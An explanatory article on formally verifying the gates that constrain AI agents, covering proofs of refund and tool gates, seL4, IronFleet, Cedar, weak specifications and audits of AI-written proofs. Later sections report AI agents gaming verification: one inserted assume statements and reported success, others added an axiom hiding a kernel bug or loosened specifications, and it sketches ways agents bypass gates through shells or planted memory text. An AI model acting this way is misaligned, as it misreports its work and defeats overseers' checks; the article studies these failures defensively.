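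The verified gate therefore has to leave the order claimed. If the crash came before the call, the gate will refuse every later request, and the customer will never receive the refund. This still counts as correct behaviour, because each refusal matches an abstract step that does nothing, and the abstract model allows such steps to repeat forever.

The specification also permits false records. If the call to the payment service gets lost, *paid* stays at 0, but the gate could still mark the order "refunded". The theorem rules out a second payment, but guaranteeing that refunds arrive would require a liveness proof, with assumptions about the payment service and about how long the server stays up.

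Some recent agent software makes the same choice as the verified gate. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate written in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant. The gate records a "dispatch reservation" before it runs a tool. From then on, an operation allowed only once is unavailable. If its outcome is unknown, the gate keeps the reservation and does not retry automatically.

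*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents another system in Lean 4, a runtime for agents that work over hours or days. The runtime also records each effect before starting it, but the paper acknowledges that a crash between an effect and the record of its result can leave a call unresolved. The part of L3M that carries out calls then has to find out what happened, or retry in a way that can't repeat the effect.

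Sankar and colleagues measured how much work an agent can still complete behind such a gate. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, they let the agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because many tasks required changes. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, their policy allowed changes under certain conditions. Task success there was 72.7% without the gate and 70.9% with a gate that explained its refusals, which was not a significant difference. The gate blocked every forbidden call that agents attempted, whereas agents without it carried out at least 33.

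### IronFleet

Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, following the style of IronFleet, a 2015 method for proving distributed systems correct. From top to bottom, IronFleet's three layers are a short specification of what the whole system does, a protocol that describes the machines and the messages they exchange, and the code that each machine runs. One refinement proof connects the code to the protocol, and another connects the protocol to the specification.

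A simple example is a lock that only one machine may hold at a time. The specification is a growing list of the machines that have held it. The protocol adds messages that pass the lock from one machine to another. The refinement proof relies on the invariant that either exactly one machine holds the lock or exactly one message in transit carries it.

IronFleet verified two realistic systems, a library that replicates a service across several machines and a key-value store. The proofs cover the code down to the bytes of each network packet. The work took about 3.7 person-years, including developing the method, and needed 7.7 lines of proof per line of executable code. The replication library's peak throughput was a little under half that of an unverified competitor.

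The unpredictable part of the system is the AI in Moon and Varshney's proof, whereas in IronFleet it is the network, which may delay, drop or duplicate any packet. Moon and Varshney prove only safety, but IronFleet's proofs also establish liveness. For example, they show that a client who keeps sending a request eventually gets a reply, provided that enough machines keep running and the network eventually delivers messages on time.

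### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied their theorem to PocketFlow, a framework for building agents. According to its README, PocketFlow has 100 lines of code, compared with 37,000 for LangGraph and 405,000 for LangChain. A developer builds an agent as a graph of nodes, where one node might ask a language model what to do next and another might search the web. According to PocketFlow's documentation, each node returns a short text label when it finishes, and the framework's dispatch loop follows the connection with that label to the next node. Moon and Varshney verified this loop.

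In the Dafny program, the AI is a method without a body. Dafny knows only that the method returns a value of the type `Action`, so the proof has to work for every such value. The type has four variants, meaning four kinds of action that the AI can request. The proof establishes three rules:

- the agent reads files only inside a configured workspace folder;
- it calls only tools on an approved list;
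- it takes no more than a configured number of steps.

The final theorem expresses these rules as conditions on every state $i$ of a run. For every recorded file path $j$ and tool call $k$ in that state,

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{StartsWith}(read\_paths_i[j],\; workspace\_root),\\
&tool\_calls_i[k] \in allowed\_tools,\\
&step\_count_i \le max\_steps.
\end{aligned}$$

The step limit prevents the agent from looping forever but doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes its task.

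The proof follows the same pattern as the refund gate's. One lemma relates the initial states and another matches each step. Three more build the abstract run, establish safety along it and carry the result back to the implementation. The three rules alone are too weak for the induction, so the proof uses a stronger invariant that, for example, links the length of the recorded history to the step counter. Language models generated the specification and the proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the agent's graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

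The Dafny compiler then turns the verified program into Python. The method without a body becomes a call to a small piece of connecting code, which gets an action from whatever model the developer has plugged in. Moon and Varshney ran the compiled program on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The theorem is about the state machine in Dafny, so applying it to the running Python program requires further assumptions.

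The exact wording of a rule also limits what the theorem covers. The file rule concerns how a path begins, so if `StartsWith` compares plain text, the path `/workspace/../secrets` passes, even though `..` tells the operating system to go up one folder and out of the workspace. Eisenach and colleagues proved a separate theorem that a path accepted by their file tools can't use `..` to leave the agent's folders. Symbolic links redirect one path to another, and the text of a path doesn't show where they lead, so the software checks them while the agent is running.

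### A more capable model

The theorem doesn't depend on the AI's training, goals or intelligence, because the proof covers every sequence of actions, including any that only a more capable AI would find.

Moon and Varshney compare forms of safety evidence by the situations they cover. Tests cover the attacks someone has tried. Alignment training can at best guarantee safety for an assumed range of inputs, and it depends on assumptions about learned behaviour that become harder to check as models improve. Their theorem covers every sequence of actions, assuming mainly that the running software matches its formal description. They argue that this assumption doesn't weaken as models become more capable, because it concerns ordinary code.

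The theorem remains true with a more capable model, but the risk to the shop can still grow because the model could do more harm with the actions it is allowed. It might refund every order in the database once, which would ruin the shop without violating the double-refund property. Eisenach and colleagues make the same point about their own system, where an attacker who takes control of a model can still do damage within that model's permissions.

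A more capable model may also be better at finding a way around the gate. The guarantee assumes complete mediation, meaning that no such way exists. If one does, the assumption is false however capable the model is. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let a program gain higher privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend running the verified software inside a sandbox to limit the damage if something bypasses the interface.

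### Narrow interfaces and the general shell

How much the theorem is worth depends on the actions the AI can choose from. The shop could offer its assistant three different tools:

| Tool | What the AI chooses | What the gate has to check |
|---|---|---|
| `refund(order)` | An order | Whether the shop has already refunded it |
| `refund(order, amount, account)` | An order, an amount and a destination | Also whether the amount is right and the account belongs to the customer |
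| `run(command)` | Any command the server can run | Everything the command might do |

With the narrowest tool, the AI can't send money to an attacker's account, because the tool always pays the customer's original account and has no field for another one. Moon and Varshney conclude that developers who want strong guarantees should put more effort into designing the interface.

Sankar and colleagues' experiments show that one extra field can cause many refused calls. They wrote a program that searches for a permitted version of a refused call and proves that the policy allows it. It succeeded for 88 of the 252 calls that the gate had refused because of a wrong value in one of their fields. In 64 of the 88, the correction was to send the refund to the original payment method. A tool that always used that method would have prevented these errors, but it would also have excluded any other legitimate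 destination.

A general shell, which runs any command, has the widest interface. Suppose a PocketFlow developer adds a shell to the list of approved tools. The AI could then use it to print a file outside the workspace. The verified software would record a call to an approved tool and no file read, so both the tool rule and the file rule would hold. The theorem would still be true, but it would no longer ensure that the agent reads only files inside the workspace. Through the same shell, the agent might also delete files or contact the payment service directly. Moon and Varshney write that the guarantee "collapses" onto the shell, meaning that what the agent can do then depends on how well something else confines the commands.

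Checking a command's text can't always show what the command will do. It may start a program that the agent just wrote, and no procedure can decide for every program what it will do. Sankar and colleagues' gate therefore stops calls to any tool whose effects it can't model, including general shell commands. Such tools accounted for 13% of the calls it stopped during attacks on DTap. In L3M, the ordinary shell runs in a sandbox without network access, and another model reviews each command before it runs. Only agents with a special permission get an unrestricted shell, and Eisenach and colleagues exclude that shell from their argument that agents stay confined.

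Much of what agents do with a shell is harmless computation, such as looping over files or filtering a list. In L3M, an agent can write a program for this in Lean and add it to its own tools without gaining new permissions. The program's type lists the kinds of effect it may use, and each effect also needs a token that only trusted code can create. A program that counts unfinished tasks in a folder can go through thousands of files, but it can't open a network connection unless its type includes network access and the agent already holds the token.

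L3M supports many more kinds of effect than the verified PocketFlow loop, but its theorems cover less of a run. Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of individual checks and argue only informally that a whole session is safe. They also have not proved that a malicious program can't affect the computer while Lean is loading it. Moon and Varshney's theorem covers whole runs, but only for an interface with four kinds of action. A wider interface needs more cases in the proof, and they have not yet applied the method to a large framework such as LangChain.

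## Where the proof stops short of the running system

The PocketFlow theorem is about a state machine in Dafny, but the agent runs as compiled Python. An error in the compiler, the Python interpreter, the operating system or the processor could let the agent read a forbidden file even though the theorem is true.

Verification usually starts with an abstract model. An operational model adds the program's real data structures and algorithms, and source code implements it. A compiler translates the source into machine code, which depends on a runtime (the libraries and support code it calls), an operating system and hardware. At each step down, developers can prove that the lower level follows the upper one, test whether it does, or assume it. Every step without a proof adds to the trusted base.

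### seL4

The usual benchmark is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code refines an abstract specification of its behaviour.

The abstract specification describes the effect of each system call without describing how the kernel achieves it. Below it is an executable specification, which contains the data structures and algorithms. The team obtained this by writing a prototype in the programming language Haskell and translating it automatically into Isabelle, a proof assistant. Programmers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C to make it fast. With $M_A$, $M_E$ and $M_C$ for the abstract specification, the executable specification and the C program, the theorems are

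$$M_E \text{ refines } M_A, \qquad M_C \text{ refines } M_E, \qquad \text{so } M_C \text{ refines } M_A.$$

Each proof uses a simulation relation, as the proof for the refund gate did. The model represents user programs as steps that may change any memory the user can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs too. The arbitrary-output model uses the same technique.

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, 11 on the proof itself and 9 on tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. The proof has 200,000 lines, including libraries and automatically generated proofs, for 8,700 lines of C. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a similar kernel would take about 6 person-years next time. Most of the effort in the first refinement step went into invariants, such as the rule that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type.

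The project has since extended the proof in both directions. The table compares the 2009 proof with the assumptions currently listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Link | 2009 | Current list |
|---|---|---|
| Security properties | Proved for a separate model of access control | Proved down to the C code |
| Abstract specification to C | Proved | Proved |
| C to machine code | Assumed | Proved on some processor architectures |
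| Assembly code | Assumed (600 lines) | Assumed (about 340 lines on ARM) |
| Boot code | Assumed (about 1,200 lines) | Assumed (about 1,200 lines) |
| Management of caches and address translation | Assumed, with some testing | Assumed, with manual review |
| Hardware | Assumed | Assumed |

The project removes the compiler from the trusted base by using automatic tools to check the compiled kernel against the C code. The compiler may still have bugs, as long as none of them affected this kernel. SampCert, a verified library that Amazon uses to protect privacy in data analysis, extracts its deployed code with a custom program instead of using the Lean compiler. That program is therefore in the trusted base instead of the compiler, according to a talk from Lean (2026).

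Isabelle also helps keep seL4's list of assumptions complete. A developer explains in the forum thread *Which code is verified?* that the whole proof fails unless every C function that the kernel's entry points call has either a proof or an explicit assumption. One exception is the kernel's own use of virtual memory. People had to work out which conditions to prove there, and no tool checks that they found them all.

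Some of the remaining assumptions matter a great deal in practice. Certain devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty driver for one of them could overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes. If the online shop ran its refund gate on seL4, it would no longer have to trust most of the operating-system kernel, but it would still have to trust the gate's interpreter, the database and some device drivers.

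### Bugs in three verified systems

Lists of assumptions don't indicate which ones are likely to fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for failures in IronFleet and two verified Coq systems, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reading code and testing, and reported them in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017).

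| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (code connecting the verified part to the network and disk) | 11 | Verdi loses data if it crashes while replacing a saved snapshot |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification doesn't require each request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reports a false program as verified |

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified systems' distributed protocols, which are the hardest part to get right and the part that the proofs covered. They found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They caution against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, but finding no protocol bugs after a deliberate search is good evidence that the proofs worked.

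Verdi's snapshot bug resembles the original refund gate. Verdi truncated the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost the data. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer sent updates in a way that allowed the network to duplicate them, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and the study found no shim-layer bugs in it.

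One of Verdi's crashes happened in code that Coq had generated from a verified recursive function. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory while listing the missing entries. The function was correct, but the model used in the proof did not include the size of the stack.

IronFleet's specification bug is the same kind of error as the double refund. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so the server has to recognise duplicates. IronFleet's server did this correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known the specification omitted this requirement and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the consistency guarantee differently.

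Two faults combined to produce the false report. Incompatible libraries in the package made the automatic prover crash. The build tool read the verifier's first message, which listed no errors, and stopped before reaching the message about the crash. As a result, the build tool would accept any program, even one that asserted "false".

Most of these failures were in a few hundred lines of code where verified and unverified parts meet. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built tests for that boundary alone, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The study concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may underestimate bugs in compilers, operating systems and hardware. Its sample was also small, with only three research prototypes.

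A more recent case shows a similar pattern. In early 2026, as de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, recounts, a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the result correct. The main theorem of this program, lean-zip, is that for any input $d$ smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level $\ell$,

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d, \ell)) = d.$$

A Claude agent then tested the program on over 105 million inputs for the blog kirancodes.me. According to the findings quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the agent found no memory errors in the application code, but it did find two bugs outside the proofs. One was a memory error in the C++ runtime that every Lean program uses. The other let an attacker make the program unavailable, and no specification covered it. The theorem above covers only data that the program itself compressed, whereas an attacker can send any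 file.

### Theorems that assume the missing link

A theorem can include the gap between model and program as one of its premises. Kim (2026), in *Mechanizing Typed Regulatory Actions for Security Tokens*, presents an Isabelle model of actions such as freezing or seizing a financial asset recorded on a blockchain. A separate, hand-written program carries out these actions. The development contains a theorem named `end_to_end_refinement`, which has a premise named `runtime_link`:

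$$\forall x:\; \mathrm{Run}(x) \Rightarrow \alpha(x, \mathrm{abs}(x)).$$

Here $\mathrm{Run}(x)$ means that the running program can perform the execution $x$, $\mathrm{abs}(x)$ is the abstract transaction assigned to $x$, and $\alpha$ is the relation that connects the two. The premise is that every real execution matches the model, which is what a refinement proof is supposed to establish. The theorem then derives consequences from this premise, for example that a rejected action leaves the state unchanged. For the refund gate, a theorem of this form would be "if the Python code follows the verified state machine, it never pays twice".

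Kim says that the theorem is conditional and that nobody has yet proved the premise. The project has other evidence about the program, including 93 tests, more than a million randomly generated calls, and 121 deliberately introduced faults, all of which the tests caught. Kim insists that these results don't amount to the missing proof. For one part of the program, a gap remains even between two machine-checked results. A tool for blockchain code proved that execution reaches a certain point under stated conditions, and Isabelle proved the numerical bounds, but no tool checks that both proofs refer to the same numbers.

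The project lists 74 obligations, of which 70 are closed, 2 don't apply, and 2 are open. The open obligations connect the model to the running program, so it would be misleading to call the proof 95% complete.

*PerMIT* has a gap higher up the chain, between a paper's definitions and their formal version. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, protect a language-model agent whose long-term memory may contain text planted by an attacker. The agent sees untrusted memories only as opaque labels until someone approves their exact content at a gate. The first of two theorems is that every value reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or approved for that tool. The second compares two runs $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ with the same user input, starting view and random choices, but possibly different untrusted memories:

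$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2).$$

$\mathrm{DT}$ is the record of everything displayed at the gate and every decision made there, and $\mathrm{Beh}$ is the agent's behaviour. Hidden memories can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays.

Lean checked both theorems for a model of the system with a single user. Jiang and colleagues list ten ways in which this model differs from the paper's definitions. Some, such as letting the attacker control the component that reads untrusted memory, make the checked theorem stronger. Others leave cases to a proof on paper. For example, if a tool call is aborted after the user has approved some of its values, the paper's rules keep those approvals for later, but the Lean model doesn't. The Lean proof also excludes the part of the system that lets many users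 share memories. No tool checks that the model matches the paper, so readers have to rely on the list and a table of correspondences.

Writing the Lean version also exposed three errors in the paper's specification. Under one of them, the agent would have seen an acknowledgement whenever untrusted text was pasted. An attacker could then have influenced the agent by choosing whether text was pasted, which would have made the second theorem false.

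L3M, the agent runtime written in Lean, has a smaller gap because its theorems are about functions in the program that runs. Eisenach and colleagues still trust the Lean compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, several programs such as Git, and the model provider's interface. They also state the limits of each theorem.

| What L3M's theorem covers | What it leaves to something else |
|---|---|
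| The runtime creates permission tokens only for permissions the agent has | A check during each build that no other code can create a token |
| Lending budget to child agents doesn't increase the total | Later loans and repayments, since the theorem covers one batch of loans |
| Undoing an edit restores the old file | Git returning the same bytes that it stored |

The assumption about Git is an explicit premise, so anyone who uses the theorem can see it. Software also analyzes each proof to determine whether the proof relies on Lean's kernel alone, on compiled code or on a named assumption. This prevents an author from simply declaring that a result has no assumptions.

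### Testing code against a verified model

Amazon's policy language Cedar is an example of what a company can do when it wants a proof but considers refinement too much work. An application sends Cedar a request, such as "may this assistant refund this order?", and Cedar answers by evaluating the relevant policies. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes software that drafts Cedar policies to constrain a language-model agent, based on the agent's instructions and tool descriptions.

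Each policy either permits or forbids something, and Cedar combines them by the rule

$$\text{allow} \iff \text{some permit policy applies} \;\wedge\; \text{no forbid policy applies}.$$

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a Lean model of Cedar's authorization logic and proofs about that model, such as a proof that requests are denied by default. Customers use a separate program written in Rust. The team chose not to prove the Rust code correct because the available tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library. They also chose not to deploy the Lean version because few developers know Lean and its compiler generates C, which is prone to memory errors.

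Instead, the team connects the two programs by differential testing. A generator produces random policies, data and requests, runs both programs on them and reports any difference. Most completely random policies would refer to things that don't exist, so the generator first creates a data format and then policies and requests that fit it. The Lean model supplies the expected answer, so nobody has to work it out by hand.

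In 2024 the Lean model had 1,673 lines, its proofs 5,714 and the Rust code 15,693. Attempting the proofs revealed 4 bugs in Cedar's policy checker. Testing found 21 more, 10 by comparing the Rust code with the Lean model (differential testing) and 11 by testing properties of the Rust code directly. Eight of those 11 involved reading and formatting policies, which the Lean model leaves out. Another talk titled *Lean* reports that about 100 million differential tests now run each night. According to the Lean project, Amazon releases a new version only if the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

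On input $x$, the Lean model returns $m(x)$ and the Rust program returns $r(x)$. The proof establishes a property $P(x, m(x))$ for every $x$. If the model and the program agree on the tested inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, then $P(x_i, r(x_i))$ holds for each of those inputs. A refinement proof would establish $P(x, r(x))$ for every $x$.

How much this difference matters depends on the bug. Testing is good at finding misunderstandings that affect many inputs, and it exercises the real compiler and libraries, which a source-level proof assumes to be correct. Cedar's tests, for example, found a bug in an outside package for reading internet addresses. But if a fault occurs for only one 64-bit number, the chance that 100 million uniformly random numbers include it is about 1 in 180 billion. Tools that steer tests towards unexecuted code, as Cedar's does, can improve those odds, but an attacker who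 has read the source code can choose that number directly.

Cedar is also easier to test than the refund gate, because its answer depends only on the policies, data and request it receives. The gate's answer depends on its history, so a tester would have to generate sequences of requests and crashes, including a crash in the short interval between the payment and the database write.

Amazon relies on testing for only some parts of Cedar. Some tools translate policies into logical formulas to answer questions about all possible requests, such as whether two sets of policies are equivalent. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) explains that subtle mistakes in the translation can silently produce wrong answers, and that testing alone is poor at finding them. Cedar's developers must therefore prove each new analysis correct, although they still trust the solver that processes the formulas.

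*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes how to avoid differential testing by generating the enforcement code from the specification and proving that the two correspond. This approach requires a less expressive policy language. According to the paper, both its method and Cedar's only "relocate" trust rather than eliminate it.

### How to read a "verified" claim

Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services, interviewed in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, discussed the risk that an agent's policy allows something its designers never intended. Cook said that formal verification eliminates this risk by "proving no such risk can exist". To find out whether that is true of a particular product, a reader can ask:

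1. What exactly is the theorem? A solver can check a policy against a written requirement, but not against an intention that nobody wrote down.
2. What are its premises, and has anyone proved them? The name of a theorem is no guide.
3. Is it about a model, the source code or the machine code? For each link below that level, has the project proved it, tested it or assumed it?
4. Who wrote the code between the verified part and the network, disk or tools, and how have they tested it?
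5. Does the proof fail when someone deliberately breaks the program? If it still passes, as it did with IronFleet's seven changed lines, the specification doesn't protect that behaviour.
6. Can a build succeed with part of the proof missing? Lean only issues a warning when an author leaves a gap with the keyword `sorry`, so Jiang and colleagues also publish a list of the axioms that their theorems use.
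7. Is the verified version the one in use? The seL4 project warns that some of its proved properties are available only on certain platforms and configurations.

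## Specifications that are proved but ask too little

IronFleet's server still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues disabled its check for duplicate requests, because the specification didn't require the check. The proof was sound, but it showed only that the code met this weak specification.

A specification can be weak in at least three ways. It may restate what the code does, including the code's mistakes. It may be vacuous, true only because the case it describes never arises in the model. Or it may also hold for a deliberately broken version of the program. Here is an example of each for the refund gate.

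| Weakness | Specification | A gate that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the code | The gate pays only while the row is "open" | The original gate, which can pay twice after a crash |
| Vacuous | If the row is "paid", the gate doesn't pay | Any gate, because no row is ever "paid" |
| Accepts a broken variant | Each request leads to at most one payment | A gate that doesn't check the row at all |

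The faulty gate passes the first specification, but the repaired gate would fail it because it changes the row to "claimed" before it pays. In the second, the author presumably meant "refunded", the word the database uses. Under the third, a customer who asks twice gets two refunds, one for each request.

Breaking the program on purpose exposes the second and third weaknesses but usually not the first, because a specification copied from the code looks strict when it rejects almost any change to that code.

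### Testing a specification by changing it

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents tools for finding weak specifications in Dafny and describes a real case that resembles the double refund. In January 2022, the company Notional Finance found that a program it had deployed on a blockchain allowed double spending. The program had passed verification, but part of its specification was vacuous.

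One of their tools adapts mutation testing, in which a tester makes small changes to a program and checks whether its tests fail. IronSpec changes the specification instead. It starts with a program that has a passing proof and alters one thing at a time in the specification $S$, for example replacing ≤ with < or one variable with another. If the altered version $S'$ is weaker than $S$ or equivalent to it, the proof would pass anyway and nobody would learn anything. IronSpec therefore asks the verifier to prove

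$$\forall p:\; S(p) \Rightarrow S'(p),$$

where $p$ stands for the values that the specification refers to, and discards $S'$ if this succeeds. It also discards alterations that make the specification vacuous. It then runs the full proof again with each remaining $S'$. If the proof passes, the program does something that $S$ doesn't require, and the developer has to decide whether $S$ should require it.

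Suppose $S$ for the repaired gate is "no two payments have the same request number". The repaired gate also satisfies $S'$, "no two payments have the same order number", so the tool would report $S'$. The runs that $S$ allows but $S'$ forbids are the double refunds, where two requests lead to two payments on one order.

The method works only if the program does more than its specification requires. With the original gate, the proof of $S'$ would fail, and the tool would discard the one alteration that reveals the problem.

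*IronSpec*, by Goldweber and colleagues, reports ten specification bugs in six real verified systems. A simple tool of about 300 lines found five of them by looking for inputs and outputs that a specification doesn't mention. In an Amazon encryption library, for instance, the specification of the encryption function left part of the output unconstrained. The library's code appeared correct, but a version that returned a single zero byte for every message would also have passed verification. According to *MutDafny* (2025), two of IronSpec's finds came from its mutation testing, which alters the specification. MutDafny's own tool alters the program instead.

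### Writing the property without seeing the code

When a language model writes the specification, it may simply describe the code it has just read. Moon and Varshney tried to prevent this when they verified the PocketFlow dispatch loop. Their software works in seven phases: it maps the agent's workflow, describes the interface, generates a specification, tests it, runs Dafny, classifies any failure and repairs the proof.

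The model that writes the safety property sees a description of the interface and a template listing the kinds of state and rules to use, but not the code. A later step reads the code and builds the state machine, and it can't alter the property. Moon and Varshney call this an information barrier. If $P$ is the property, $I$ the implementation, $R$ the interface description and template, and $\theta$ the weights of the model, then $P$ depends only on $R$ and $\theta$, so

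$$\mathrm{MI}(P;\, I \mid R, \theta) = 0.$$

$\mathrm{MI}$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The equation means that someone who already knows $R$ and $\theta$ learns nothing more about the code from the property. The barrier keeps the implementation out of the prompt, but it can't block information about the code that comes through the interface description, which is made by exploring the code, or through a model that may remember public code from its training.

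The specification then has to pass three tests.

- Resolution: Dafny must be able to parse and type-check the files within 30 seconds.
- Vacuity: the software cuts the invariant down to a basic well-formedness condition and empties the proofs of the lemmas. Verification must now fail. If it succeeds, the specification demanded nothing that needed proving.
- Discrimination: a language model inserts a plausible modelling error, and verification must fail again.

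The last two tests change only the proof file, so they show that Dafny rejects a faulty proof, not that a faulty program would violate the property. Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's check for duplicates, but neither of these tests disables the dispatch loop's check for approved tools.

Moon and Varshney made four runs on two workflows, an agent that reads files and an agent that looks up documents before answering a question. Every path through both workflows passed the three tests, and Dafny verified each path in under three seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Without the barrier, token use was 25% to 56% higher because the model also read the whole code repository.

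The specifications written without the barrier contained traces of the code, such as line numbers in comments and an extra condition on the recorded history, but none of them merely restated the code. The runs show that the barrier saves tokens, but not that it prevented a bad specification.

### The rule about an empty field

The document workflow exposed a failure that all three tests missed. The template had no field for the workflow's main effect. With the barrier, the model recorded the effect in an existing field with a similar purpose. Without the barrier, the model detected the mismatch and left that field empty. The safety rule about the field then held in every state because the field never contained anything that could violate it.

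Suppose the template for the online shop has a list called *payments* and a rule that no order appears in it twice:

$$\forall j < k < |payments|:\; payments[j].order \ne payments[k].order.$$

The assistant in this shop compensates customers with vouchers, but the template has no field for them. If the model leaves *payments* empty, the rule is true because there are no two entries to compare. Dafny will therefore report that the system is verified even though the assistant can issue a hundred vouchers for one broken lamp.

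The vacuity test misses the problem because it checks the proof as a whole. Removing the invariant makes the proof fail for other reasons, mostly to do with keeping the state machine consistent, and the test counts that failure as a pass. Moon and Varshney conclude that the software also needs to check each safety rule separately before the final verification, by confirming that some reachable state has an entry in the field the rule describes. A model checker can do this by trying to prove that *payments* is always empty and finding a counterexample.

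For the double-refund rule, the check should require two entries, since a list with one entry still has no pairs. It would still miss a shop that records its cash refunds but not its vouchers. To catch that, someone has to list the effects the agent can have and confirm that each one changes a variable used in a rule, much as a modeler does when choosing the failure-relevant state.

### Auditing proofs written by AI

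An AI agent that can't prove a theorem may change the theorem. Suppose the task is to prove that the original refund gate never pays twice, which is false. A proof assistant would accept a proof after any one of three changes. The agent could weaken the statement from *paid* ≤ 1 to *paid* ≤ 2, keep the statement but redefine *paid* to count only payments recorded in the database, or add an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that servers never crash between paying and recording.

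Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ProsaBuddy*, describe an audit against such changes. Their agents write proofs that tasks in real-time systems meet their deadlines, using Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. A person writes the theorem, and the software stores a copy of the file before the agent starts. The agent works in a sandbox where it can read the trusted libraries but not modify them. When it submits a proof, a separate process makes three checks:

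1. Rocq must accept the file, with no unfinished goals.
2. The proof itself may contain only commands that advance the proof or ask about its state. Commands that add an axiom, a definition or new notation cause a rejection.
3. Outside the proof, the submitted file must have the same syntax tree as the stored original, apart from imports of trusted libraries at the top.

The audit may reject a valid proof, for example if the agent added a harmless definition. It also enlarges the trusted base. Rocq's kernel alone checks whether a proof is valid, but the audit relies on the compiler, the libraries, the program that extracts the syntax tree and the audit script, which nobody has verified.

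Liu and colleagues present these tricks as things an agent might do, but in two other projects, agents did something similar. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for verification. When one agent couldn't prove some conditions, it inserted statements telling the verifier to assume them, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began marking sections of code as exempt from proof. Philipp couldn't ban all exemptions because some code, such as the code for network connections, legitimately needs them.

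The other project, described in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), used Claude agents to write a proof about xv6, a small operating system for teaching. One agent missed a bug in the kernel, changed the code and added an axiom that hid the problem. Early in the project, agents also changed the specifications of individual functions to make them easier to prove. The researchers then put specifications and proofs in separate files to make clear to agents which files they should leave alone. The proof of the main theorem fails if the pieces don't fit together, so mistakes in these intermediate specifications matter less than they might seem to.

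The project's most instructive error was in a theorem stating that the file system survives crashes. The theorem assumed that the computer starts with a fresh disk after every reboot, so it didn't cover the disk that the crash had left behind. Comparing files would not have caught this. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read all of it and learned of the problem only when they asked whether the work was finished.

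ProsaBuddy's audit can protect a theorem that a person has chosen, but in this case the agents had helped to write the theorem. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) proposes a way to make such theorems easier to review. The agent supplies a simpler version of each specification, along with a proof that the original implies it. A reader who finds the simpler version sufficient can rely on it without studying the original. The method also forbids agents that write proofs from weakening a statement to make it provable.

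### What a proof costs now

The xv6 proof took 102 days, including the development of a new framework, and cost less than \$3,000 in Claude subscriptions, not counting rented cloud computers or the researchers' time. Even if both researchers had worked every day, the total would be about seven person-months. The proof of seL4, a kernel of similar size, took about 20 person-years. The comparison is rough because the two theorems differ, but unlike the original seL4 proof, the xv6 proof goes down to the machine code and a detailed model of the processor.

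Smaller projects support the same conclusion. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the verification of one encryption scheme, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer on a similar task. Philipp estimates that supervision now costs 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand, but the estimate is based on a single comparison. In *Vero* (2026), which tests whether agents can build entire verified code repositories, the median cost of a complete success was \$9 to \$43 for three of the agents. Their unfinished attempts cost more, with medians of \$15 to \$53.

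Proofs that take little effort often establish only weak properties. Most of Philipp's modules come with a proof that they won't crash or read outside their memory, but not a proof that they compute the right result. In one module, an agent swapped two inputs when deriving the keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. All the proofs passed because no specification covered the order of the inputs. Philipp found the mistake when the program failed to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, a standard implementation.

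The same limitation affects a much larger effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, produced with the company Theorem. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the project avoided writing specifications by using the libraries' existing fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed random data to a library to look for crashes. An agent proves that no input under 64 megabytes crashes the harness. This work uncovered hundreds of bugs.

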